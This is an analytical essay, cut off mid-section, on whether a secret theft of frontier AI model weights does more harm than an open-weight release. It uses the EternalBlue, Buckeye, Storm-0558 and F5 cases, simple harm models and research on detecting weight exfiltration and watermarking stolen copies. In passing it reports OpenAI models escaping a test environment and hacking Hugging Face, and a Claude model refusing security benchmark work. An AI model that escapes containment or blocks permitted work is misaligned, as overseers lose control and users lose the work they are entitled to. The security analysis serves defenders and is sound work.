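EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over computers across a network. The agency used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to the training organisation SANS's summary of a May 2017 Washington Post investigation. An employee told the Post that using it was like fishing with dynamite. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) cites the same investigation's finding that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should reveal it.

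In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that it claimed to have taken from the Equation Group, the name security companies use for the NSA's hackers. It offered the full collection to the highest bidder. In January 2017 it posted screenshots showing that it had EternalBlue. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, interprets the screenshots as telling the NSA that any flaw in the collection could become public at any time.

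NSA officials warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, according to a Post report cited in Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft cancelled its regular monthly patches in February and released a fix on 14 March. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) reports that Microsoft thanked a long list of people for reporting flaws that month but named nobody for this one, which makes sense if the tip came from the agency.

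The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and many other tools on 14 April (CISA, *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits*, 2017). Microsoft responded that it had already patched most of the exploits (*Protecting customers and evaluating risk*, 2017). In May attackers built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. It hit more than 300,000 computers (International Business Times, *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*). Microsoft's president publicly confirmed that the exploits came from the NSA (Techdirt, *Microsoft Is PISSED OFF At The NSA Over WannaCry Attack*, 2017). NotPetya, another destructive program that used the leaked tools, followed in June. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack at billions of dollars.

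The worst damage came after the leak was public, about two months after Microsoft had released a patch that many victims had not installed. This counts against the view that secrecy does the most harm. The way victims were warned may partly explain why they had not installed the patch. Goodin reports that NSA officials did not make clear to the outside world how serious the flaw was. Administrators received the patch in March without being told that strangers already had a working exploit for the flaw.

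Still, the patch existed because the NSA knew about the theft. If it hadn't known, it would have had little reason to give up a tool it had protected for five years, and every Windows computer with the flaw would have been unpatched when the tool leaked in April. The thieves had also announced themselves, which a government with a stolen model would have good reason not to do.

### Buckeye's private copy

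A group that other researchers link to China had been secretly using some of the same tools, according to *Buckeye*, a report the security company Symantec published in May 2019. The earliest attack Symantec found hit a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, and an hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Both times it installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor (a hidden way back into a computer), more than a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked that program.

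The NSA may have lost these tools by using them. Symantec's best guess is that Buckeye captured network traffic from an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. The group never used the control program that NSA hackers used to manage their tools, which suggests that it had only a few of those tools. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also worked on newer versions of Windows than the leaked one, so it probably came from a source other than the leak. Symantec considered a badly secured NSA server or a rogue insider less likely.

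Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own exploit, which relied on two flaws that Microsoft didn't know about. One let the attacker run code on the target, and the other revealed the target's memory layout, which the exploit required. Two of the tools in the Shadow Brokers' collection used the first flaw but found the memory layout in other ways.

Both flaws had been in the same exploit since 2016, but Microsoft fixed the leaked one two years before the other, which shows how much the leak mattered to defenders. Microsoft repaired the code-running flaw in the March 2017 update that also stopped EternalBlue, almost a year after Buckeye began exploiting it. The memory-layout flaw was not in the leaked collection, so defenders had no particular reason to look for it. Symantec found it and reported it in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it on 12 March 2019, almost three years after the attack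 in Hong Kong.

This is only one pair of flaws, and a flaw that reveals memory layout is less dangerous by itself, so people might have taken longer to find it anyway. But the pair fits the claim that defenders act when a danger becomes visible. Someone kept working on the exploit even after the repairs, and the newest copy Symantec saw dated from eleven days after the last patch.

Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News he was surprised that the group could use the tools for so long without anyone noticing. Victims of the 2016 attacks had little chance of understanding what had hit them, because until the Shadow Brokers' final release, outsiders had no copy of DoublePulsar to compare with what they found.

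The known damage from secret use, however, looks far smaller. Symantec names targets in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, and thinks the aim was to steal information. The list is surely incomplete, and it is harder to put a value on stolen secrets than on locked computers, but the hidden damage would have to be very large to match WannaCry and NotPetya. Buckeye had a similar tool for more than a year and used it sparingly. This case doesn't settle whether thieves in general would show the same restraint.

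### A Microsoft key from 2016

When someone signs in to an email account, the service issues a token, a digital pass that the person's browser sends with each request. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys, and its servers accept any token with a valid signature. Someone who steals a signing key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

In 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to break into Exchange Online mailboxes. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts, concluded that the intrusion should never have happened.

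Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand, but they stopped altogether in 2021 after the manual process led to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The 2016 key should have opened only personal accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts too. With both, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

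The group set up a server for the operation on 15 May 2023 and was reading email within days. The operation may have begun earlier, since Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. The intruders got into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

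The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June, before Microsoft had noticed it, because the department had paid for detailed logs and its staff had written an alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the next day. According to the Board, few other victims, if any, had bought the same logs, and a smaller organisation would have struggled to analyse them.

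For the next ten days Microsoft assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which did not help the investigation. On 26 June Microsoft realised that the intruders were making their own tokens. The Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, two days earlier, so one of the dates may be slightly off. Either way, Microsoft shut the intruders out less than two weeks after the State Department's call. They immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

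Cancelling the key also helped the investigation. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every later attempt to use it had to come from the intruders. Investigators could search the logs for the key and work out which accounts the group had reached.

Microsoft could not work out how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It examined 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break its cryptography. In September 2023 it said publicly that the most probable explanation was that a program had crashed in 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory with the key inside, and that Storm-0558 had then found the snapshot through an engineer's account. By November Microsoft had told the Board that it had never found a snapshot containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft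 still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen.

The Board considered Microsoft's not knowing how the key was stolen far worse than the loss of the key alone, because a company that can't explain a theft doesn't know whether the way in is still open. Without an explanation, nobody can say how long Storm-0558 had the key. The group broke into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. If it took the key then, it had the key for about two years before the first known misuse, and no record shows what it did in that time.

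Victims also learned of the theft unevenly. Microsoft notified the Commerce Department on 23 June, and the department at first understood that the intruders had taken data on 21 June. Later logs showed that their access began on 6 June. Some individual victims ignored Microsoft's messages, thinking they were spam, so the FBI contacted account owners itself. The public learned of the intrusion on 11 July.

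### F5's source code

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of equipment and software that directs and filters traffic for large networks. Its customers include 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. F5 disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), an investor filing dated 15 October 2025, that hackers working for a state had gained long-term access to its systems. They took part of BIG-IP's source code, information about flaws that F5 was still repairing, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

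F5 had known about the break-in since 9 August. People briefed by the company said it happened in late 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025). They said the hackers got in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed against the company's advice to its customers. The intruders were then almost inactive for more than a year. Many companies delete their logs after about a year because storage is expensive, so an intruder who waits that long can outlast the evidence of the break-in. F5 declined to comment on this account.

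Another 67 days passed between F5's discovery and its announcement. On 12 September the US Justice Department decided that delaying public disclosure was warranted. F5 used some of the time to prepare, and The Stack reports that it replaced cryptographic keys and certificates two days before the announcement. On the day itself it released patches for 44 flaws, according to Tenable's *F5 BIG-IP breach*. The patches covered the flaws the thieves had read about, as BeyondMachines' *F5 Networks reports major nation state breach* explains.

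American and British agencies then issued warnings within hours, and a senior US official spoke of potentially catastrophic compromises, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). CISA gave federal agencies until 22 October to install the patches, take exposed management pages off the public internet and disconnect equipment too old to get updates. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) passed the same deadline on to companies that sell cloud services to the government.

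F5 had a reasonable case for waiting. A warning in August, before the patches were ready, would have helped other attackers find the flaws, and customers could have done little except disconnect their equipment. F5 also knew of no critical flaws among those it was still repairing and had seen nobody exploit them. But for those 67 days, its customers relied on equipment with unrepaired flaws that a hostile state had studied, and they could not decide for themselves whether to take that risk.

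F5 initially underestimated the severity of one flaw. In October 2025 it disclosed a flaw in the part of BIG-IP that controls who may log in, and said it could be used to make the system fail, according to Field Effect's *CISA adds updated F5 BIG‑IP APM vulnerability to the KEV catalog* (2026). In March 2026 F5 learned that an attacker could use it to run code, and confirmed that someone had exploited it. Benjamin Harris of the security company watchTowr, quoted in The Hacker News' *F5 BIG-IP APM Exploitation* (2026), thinks many administrators had given the flaw low priority because of the original description. CISA then gave federal agencies three days to fix it. In early April the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, still counted more than 14,000 systems at risk, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026).

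Attackers were already exploiting another critical flaw in the same component when F5 patched it in September (The Hacker News, *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). Nobody has publicly connected either flaw to the stolen files. Hackers study F5's products with or without the source code, so the attacks may be unrelated to the theft. But attacks using a flaw found in the stolen code would probably look much the same to outsiders.

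### How long each silence lasted

| Secret | When taken | When the owner knew | When defenders were told | What they then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tools held by the Shadow Brokers | Unknown, but by August 2016 | By January 2017 at the latest | Patch on 14 March 2017, public leak on 14 April | Many had still not installed the patch when WannaCry struck in May |
| NSA tools used by Buckeye | By 31 March 2016, probably rebuilt from traffic | Unknown | May 2019 | Both flaws already had patches, so users could only check for old intrusions |
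| Microsoft's signing key | Unknown, between 2016 and May 2023 | About 26 June 2023 | Some victims from 19 June 2023, the public on 11 July | Microsoft cancelled the key around 24 June, after telling the first victims, and victims looked for what they had lost |
| F5's source code and flaw records | Unknown, after a break-in reported as late 2023 | 9 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | F5 released patches the same day, and federal agencies had a week to install them |

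F5 took more than a year and a half to discover the intruders and a little over two months to tell its customers. Microsoft went public about two weeks after it understood what had happened, but the intruders had been reading email for at least a month before anyone noticed, and may have had the key for much longer. Faster disclosure would have helped in both cases, but it could have shortened only the smaller part of the delay.

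Owners also depended on luck or other people to discover the thefts. A customer alerted Microsoft, and the Shadow Brokers advertised what they had. F5 was the only owner whose security staff found the intruders, and by then the files had been taken. The table includes only thefts that someone eventually discovered, so typical delays may well be longer.

How well defenders could respond to a warning depended on how many of them had to act. Microsoft could cancel one key on its own servers and protect every customer, including those who had never heard of the problem. F5 could write patches, but each customer had to install them. After Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue, millions of computer owners had to install the update, and WannaCry spread around the world because many of them had not.

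### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

The Shadow Brokers published finished attack tools, which criminals could use within weeks but which helped defenders do little beyond test their own systems. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so the billions of dollars in damage from WannaCry and NotPetya probably overstate what a comparable open release would cost. That damage is better evidence of what could happen if a thief stole weights, used them to build a collection of exploits and then lost control of the collection.

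Using a hacking tool can also reveal it. If Symantec is right, the NSA exposed its tools to Buckeye by using them in an attack, and Symantec later caught Buckeye's exploit when Buckeye used it. Storm-0558's forged tokens appeared in Microsoft's logs. An attacker with a stolen model would leave behind the exploits it wrote, but the victims could not recover the model from them. The thief would lose one exploit with each discovery and could then use the model to write another.

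The theft of F5's source code is the closest match to a theft of model weights, because the code helps a thief find new flaws for as long as customers run it, and F5 cannot get it back. CISA's directive warned that the thief could search the code for unknown flaws and build exploits for them, and it covered the whole range of F5's main products. This is evidence that officials will act on a theft of capability before they see any resulting attack. But agencies could list their F5 equipment and work through it in a week. A model like Mythos Preview can find flaws in almost any software, so a similar order after a theft of weights would leave agencies with no obvious list to check.

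The biggest difference between stolen model weights and stolen hacking tools or keys is that the owner can't disable the weights after learning of the theft. A patch stops an exploit on every computer where the patch is installed, and cancelling a key makes all copies of it useless at once.

The Microsoft case is a favorable example for the argument that secrecy is harmful, because Microsoft could end the harm almost as soon as it understood it. Nearly all the damage therefore came while it didn't know. If Anthropic discovered a theft of Mythos Preview, defenders could only begin an emergency response, and would remain exposed until they had repaired or disconnected the affected systems. Secrecy would account for a smaller share of the harm than in the Microsoft case, even if the total harm were much larger.

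In other ways stolen weights are worse, because they can't be patched and don't expire. Patches and expiry dates protect people even when they don't know that a theft has happened. If Microsoft had retired its key in March 2021 as planned, any stolen copy would have stopped working, whether or not anyone knew of it. Microsoft also patched the code-running flaw that Buckeye was using in 2017, apparently without knowing that the group was using it. Defenders in a window like Project Glasswing's get some of the same protection, since a secret thief can no longer use any flaw they repair. But they have to repair the flaws one by one, and the thief can keep using the stolen model to look for those they haven't reached.

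## Would a thief who guards the secret do less harm than an open release?

The NSA's tools did the most damage after the Shadow Brokers published them, while Buckeye, which used its own copies in secret, spied on a few targets. A stolen AI model might follow the same pattern, because a thief who keeps the theft secret is only one attacker and has reasons to be careful, whereas any criminal who can rent a large enough machine can use an open-weight model.

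### One thief against thousands

The harm from a new capability depends on how many actors attack with it, how intensively each one attacks, and what share of the backlog is still unrepaired. Multiplying these together for each month and adding up the results gives a rough total.

Suppose a state steals a model two months into a six-month window and attacks with an intensity of 1. If defenders don't find out and keep repairing at an even pace, exposure is 1.33 backlog-months, so the harm is 1 × 1.33. Now suppose a company instead releases an equally capable open-weight model on the same day. Defenders hear about it, triple their pace and cut exposure to 0.44 backlog-months. But the state can download the model too, and so can other attackers. If 1,000 criminal groups each attack a hundredth as intensively as the state, they add an intensity of 10, and the harm is (1 + 10) × 0.44, or about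 4.9.

The table gives the harm for different numbers of groups. Its last column assumes that half the backlog stays open until month 6 whatever anyone does, as may happen with old PHP servers.

| Event in month 2 | Harm if defenders can repair everything | Harm if half the backlog stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret theft by one state | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Open release, 10 criminal groups join in | 0.49 | 2.44 |
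| Open release, 100 groups | 0.89 | 4.44 |
| Open release, 200 groups | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| Open release, 1,000 groups | 4.89 | 24.4 |

If defenders can repair everything, the open release does more harm than the theft once more than 200 groups join in. If half the backlog stays open, 20 groups are enough, because the alarm then cuts exposure by a factor of only 1.2. In general, the release does more harm when the other attackers' combined intensity, as a multiple of the thief's, exceeds the factor by which the alarm cuts exposure, minus one.

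The result depends heavily on the invented figure of a hundredth, and some evidence suggests that criminals could do a good deal more than that. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He often gave only vague instructions, and the models looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploits and collected the data. Strong attacks have also become cheap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the $1,000 Firefox attack GLM-5.3 built could steal saved passwords and login cookies from anyone who opened a web page. Firefox has some 200 million users.

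But an attacker still has to get people to visit the page. Lambert uses this example to argue that an exploit is only one step, and that several things have to go wrong before anyone is harmed. Zhang distinguishes attackers by their skill, money and organisation. Most people who download a model will lack at least one of these, while a state that can steal weights from a leading company will have plenty of each.

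The table also puts both events on the same day, which is unlikely. A thief can steal a model as soon as the developer finishes it, but an open release has to wait until another company catches up. Antirez, who created the Redis database, makes this argument in a blog post, writing that "the real risk is leaks, not releases" because open models come out after testing and after similar models have been available through an API for some time.

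Timing matters a great deal in the toy model. A secret theft at launch gives the thief the whole backlog, and exposure by month 6 is 3 backlog-months. By month 5 only a sixth of the backlog is left, so an open release then leads to exposure of about 0.08 backlog-months by month 6, even if defenders do not speed up. The other attackers would need about 35 times the thief's intensity to make the release worse than the theft. If half the backlog stays open throughout, they would still need about seven times the thief's intensity.

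The objection that an open release reaches more attackers therefore holds if the theft and the release happen on the same day, because a few dozen capable criminal groups could be enough to make the release worse. It is much weaker if the theft comes months before anyone else can match the model.

### A thief with reasons to hold back

Every attack with a stolen model risks revealing where the attacker got the ability. A cautious thief might therefore use the model so rarely that the theft does little harm.

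Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model this kind of restraint mathematically in *Timing of cyber conflict*. An attacker holds a resource, such as an exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about, and decides each year whether to use it. The attacker knows this year's stakes but can only estimate later ones. Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and persistence (P) is the chance if the attacker does not.

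The attacker sets a threshold and uses the resource only when the stakes reach it. If p is the chance that they do in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the value today of one unit of gain next year, the resource is worth

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

A high threshold saves the resource for occasions that matter, but the attacker may lose it before one comes. Axelrod and Iliev give an example where the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. If persistence is 10% and stealth is 5%, the best threshold is 1, which means using the resource at once. If persistence is 100% and stealth is 50%, the best threshold is 4. With persistence at 80%, raising stealth from 10% to 70% lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. Waiting is best when using the resource is likely to ruin it, when it would last if left unused, and when the highest stakes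 are rare.

A stolen model meets only the last of these conditions. The thief's lead is short, because an open-weight model is likely to match the stolen one within months. Using the model doesn't ruin it, since a victim can recover an exploit but not the model that wrote it. Rare, very high stakes favour waiting, but a short lead can outweigh them. If the six possible stakes double from 1 to 32, with persistence at 10% and stealth at 5%, the formula still gives the lowest stake, 1, as the best threshold for using the model.

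The formula leaves out the political consequences of getting caught, which could be serious for a state, and the chance that the developer would then close the thief's way in. These risks still give a thief reason to avoid conspicuous attacks, but they don't apply to searching for flaws, which the thief can do on private machines without touching a victim. A careful thief would probably use the model heavily to find flaws, build up a collection of exploits, and seldom attack.

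A collection of secret software flaws used to stay useful for a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which outsiders independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years. In August 2026, by contrast, Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the root cause of the same PHP flaw within two weeks. Axelrod and Iliev expected that more effort to find flaws would shorten the life of each one and lead its holder to use it sooner. A programme like Project Glasswing may therefore give a thief a reason to use the flaws sooner.

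The thief can act quickly without attracting much attention, for example by using each exploit once to install a backdoor and then waiting, as the hackers inside F5 reportedly did. Sparing use can also do serious damage. Stuxnet, the program that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, avoided detection for 17 months, partly because it sped up some of the machines only in short bursts.

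A thief is also likely to be most cautious during the window and less so once a public release closes it. In May 2026, a series of browser exploits as good as those from Mythos Preview would have led people to ask who had such a model. By September, the obvious suspects would have been anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3. Lee's worry about tracing attacks that use Chinese AI also applies to a thief who poses as a user of it.

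Criminals behave differently, according to the same mathematical model. A stolen credit card is worth about as much this year as next, so their stakes hardly vary, and they do best to use a resource immediately and for as long as it works. An open release would therefore cause visible harm sooner.

Restraint makes a secret theft less harmful during the window, especially for ordinary companies that no state has much interest in. For a ministry or a power company, restraint may only postpone the harm. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see while the stakes are low, because the attacker may be waiting for higher stakes.

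### What does a skilled state gain?

The states most able to steal a model need it least, because they employ expert hackers, keep their own stocks of exploits and may have strong models of their own. The NSA, for example, used EternalBlue for years before any AI model could write an exploit. The relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do.

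Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, doubts that the capability adds much for most attackers. Sanabria had seen plenty of evidence of criminals using AI for phishing messages, fake websites and parts of attacks, but little sign that they commonly used it to create zero-days. Known flaws that are years old still give them all the access they want, and attackers rarely do extra work unless they have to.

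Epoch AI's June review of Mythos Preview gives a second reason to doubt the gain, at least in finding flaws. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, but could not tell how much better it was than earlier models at finding flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching.

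Google has published evidence on the other side. In May its researchers reported the first known case of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day exploit (Rowe, *Google Reports a First*, 2026). At the end of September, two weeks after Sanabria's article, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws and what types of flaw they find.

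Google's November findings were mostly about speed. State groups and criminals had both begun to use sets of cooperating AI agents to get through the stages of a break-in faster (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). One such system wrote and launched exploits with no human involvement (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The flaws it used already had patches, so Sanabria may be right that attackers seldom need new ones. But a patch helps only those who have installed it, and a system like this gives defenders less time to do so. TeamT5's count of attacks by Chinese state groups, which more than doubled with the help of open-weight models, likewise suggests a gain in volume.

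A skilled state would therefore gain mainly speed and the ability to attack more targets at once, since even a large agency has a limited number of experts. It would gain less from the model's ability to find flaws, unless it attacked software as carefully checked as a browser. An ambitious state with few specialists would gain much more, but it is less likely to get past a leading company's security.

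But Sanabria's argument also applies to an open release. If ordinary criminals don't need new flaws, a Mythos-class model adds little to what they can do, and giving it to thousands of them would do less harm than the objection from numbers implies. Uren thinks the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do the same with a model that runs on his own machine. If the argument is a reason to play down a secret theft, it is also a reason to lower the estimate of harm from an open release, probably by more, since criminals make up most of the extra attackers.

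### Defenders who already assume a breach

Security teams have long followed the advice to "assume breach", or plan as if an intruder were already inside. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI recommended the usual basics: regular updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. These help against any attacker, with or without a stolen model. On this view, a well-run organisation should already be doing whatever news of a theft would prompt it to do.

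That is true only if the organisation can neither work faster nor change the order of its work. The owners of PHP websites who went offline in October could do at least one of these, and they had received the same general advice as everyone else. Visible news has had this effect on software developers too. Shortly after the release of GLM-5.3-Flash, the developer jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, were running out of time, and called on the whole industry to fix its flaws while it still could. The basic advice had not changed that week, but anyone could now download a cheap model capable of dangerous hacking.

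Governments also respond to events. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, published a call to action on AI-assisted attacks. It came after open-weight models had visibly improved. Uren agrees with the agencies and takes the call to mean that they no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from attackers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people would much rather react to a disaster than prepare for one. It predicts that if criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, governments will step in long before the internet collapses. It contrasts these criminals with a patient superintelligent AI that avoids alerting its victims until it is ready to strike. A state with a stolen model has the same reason to stay quiet, so its victims would never get the early shock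 that prompts action.

The objection holds for a team with no spare capacity and nothing it can disconnect, and for the rare team that already works exactly as it would if it knew about the theft. Most organisations fall between these, and a warning would help them more by changing which systems they protect first than by making them patch faster.

### What if everyone should have the model anyway?

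Many people in the AI industry think exclusive access was never worth much, so losing it early does little harm. They point out that closed models stay ahead of open-weight models for only months and keep good tools from most of the people who need them.

Microsoft's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They included eight of the twelve organisations that launched Project Glasswing, among them Google, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release, but argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may not be able to tell.

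Supporters of open models also cite the breach that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2. In July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test escaped their testing environment, used a zero-day and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Like Hugging Face, the safety group SaferAI found that a leading American model would not help with security work. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark, while GLM-5.2 never refused.

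According to antirez, the people most at risk are open-source maintainers outside the official programmes, who can't find all the bugs in their own code. Attackers, however, can get access to leading models or train open ones further. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe makes a similar complaint on behalf of startups and independent researchers, who help invent new defences and lose out when companies or governments restrict models.

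Others think people overrated the model itself. Lambert, who thought the world could have coped with an open Mythos in April, expected "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that the model would be a disaster in the hands of criminals or hostile states. In a reply to critics, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he gave even odds that people had exaggerated its abilities.

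Not everyone accepts that open models favour defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard everything, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the short-term advantage. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but acknowledge that it can also help defenders. Both sides have financial interests. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, and Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed ones.

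Open models help defenders who struggle to find flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small library can now search it for flaws with a model close to Mythos Preview in capability, without needing anyone's approval. Open models help much less with installing patches, which jyn calls the remaining hard part.

Whatever its merits, this case suggests that a secret theft is more harmful than an open release, because the benefits it describes depend on defenders having the model. After a covert theft, the thief can use the model to search the library, but the volunteer can't. The letter's signatories and antirez fear this imbalance, so they have good reason to consider a theft worse than a release. Only the claim that people overrated the model suggests that a theft is less dangerous, and it suggests the same of an open release.

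### When each is worse

Secret theft does more harm than an open release when it happens early, while most of the backlog is unfixed and no rival is close to matching the model. The thief must also be skilled enough to use the model well, and defenders must be able to act differently if warned. By these standards, a theft of Mythos Preview in April would probably have done more harm than the release of GLM-5.3 did in August, at least to the governments and large companies that a rival state wants to spy on.

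Open release does more harm than secret theft when it happens at about the same time as the theft would have, and many capable criminals can use the model to attack systems that will never be patched. It also does more harm when defenders are already working at full capacity and can't disconnect anything, because they can then do almost nothing with the warning it gives them. For example, a small hospital with old servers and no state secrets has more to fear from GLM-5.3 than from a spy agency with a private copy of Mythos.

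A theft can also turn into a release if the thief loses control of the stolen model or of the exploits it has written. Thousands of attackers then get them while defenders are still working to the old deadline.

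## Can a theft be detected, and would defenders be told?

A theft stays secret until somebody notices it and tells the people who are repairing software. The developer has its best chance of noticing during the copying, because the weights have to leave its machines. After that, detection depends mostly on what the thief does with the copy.

### Alarms on outgoing data

The weights of a leading model are large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4 takes up 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 terabytes, and that a customer who reads ten pages of its text a day receives 240,000 bits. A service with 100 million such customers would send out about 24 trillion bits a day, slightly less than the size of the model. Copying out the whole model in a day would more than double that traffic, which even a crude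 alarm should catch.

A developer can also limit the data leaving the servers that hold the weights to about what customers need. Copying the weights then takes longer, which gives defenders more time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues consider such limits one of the simplest and most effective defences. The limits protect less when a model also produces video, because half an hour of video a day comes to more than 9 billion bits per customer. Developers can keep the limit low by using separate servers to send out finished images and video.

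A server that answers customers' requests should be easier to monitor than an ordinary office network, because it does one predictable job and software can check that everything leaving it has the expected format. But demand for AI models varies a good deal, and an alarm set to ignore those swings may miss something important. Some chips can also block software that the developer has not approved. None of these network measures would stop an employee who walks out with a storage device, a case that Brown and colleagues leave out.

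A developer's chance of noticing a theft depends heavily on how long the copying takes. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which would cut the copying time from months to days. They ran their full tests only on small models, so the figure for a leading model is uncertain. Larger models did seem easier to compress.

If p is the chance that the developer notices on any given day, its chance of noticing within T days is 1 − (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues use 0.1% for p and call the value highly situational. The table shows the chance of noticing for several values:

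| Chance of noticing per day | If copying takes 90 days | If copying takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 60% | 3% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 27% |
| 25% | Over 99% | 58% |

If copying the weights takes 90 days, a developer with a daily detection chance of just under 1% has an even chance of catching the theft before it finishes. If copying takes three days, the developer needs a daily chance of about 21%. A weekly review of the logs would be nearly useless against the three-day copy, at least for stopping the theft.

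Detecting a theft too late to stop it can still end the secrecy. Brown and colleagues count any theft that finishes unnoticed as a success for the attacker, which makes sense for a company protecting its property. But if a developer reads its logs a week later and discovers that its weights were copied, it has still learned nearly everything that defenders outside the company need to know.

### Recognising a stolen copy

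A developer that missed the copying might recognise its model later. A model's typical wordings and mistakes serve as a fingerprint. The developer can also train the model to respond to a hidden trigger, like the secret phrase in Banerjee's example. Both methods require somebody to send requests to the suspect model, so they can't detect a copy that runs on a spy agency's own machines.

Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark, a faint pattern that the developer adds to the weights. It encodes 128 bits, enough to record the time and the data centre or server. Because adding it takes about a tenth of a second on one chip, a developer could mark every server's copy differently. The researchers marked one layer of a model and then trained it further, as a thief might to remove its refusals. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits came out wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the complete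 message. They did not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. Two other defences they tried, which change the weights to make them harder to compress or to piece together, gave weaker protection.

A dated watermark in a stolen copy of the weights could show defenders when the theft happened and which months of their own logs to search. Microsoft never learned when Storm-0558 took its signing key, so it could not say how far back the danger went.

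But the developer has to get hold of the stolen copy to read the date, so the watermark is much better at dating a theft than at revealing one. The copy might turn up on a public website, on a server that police have seized, or on a disk that a defector brings out. In the first case the theft is no longer secret, and the other two depend on luck or on somebody else's spies.

### Informants and suspicious attacks

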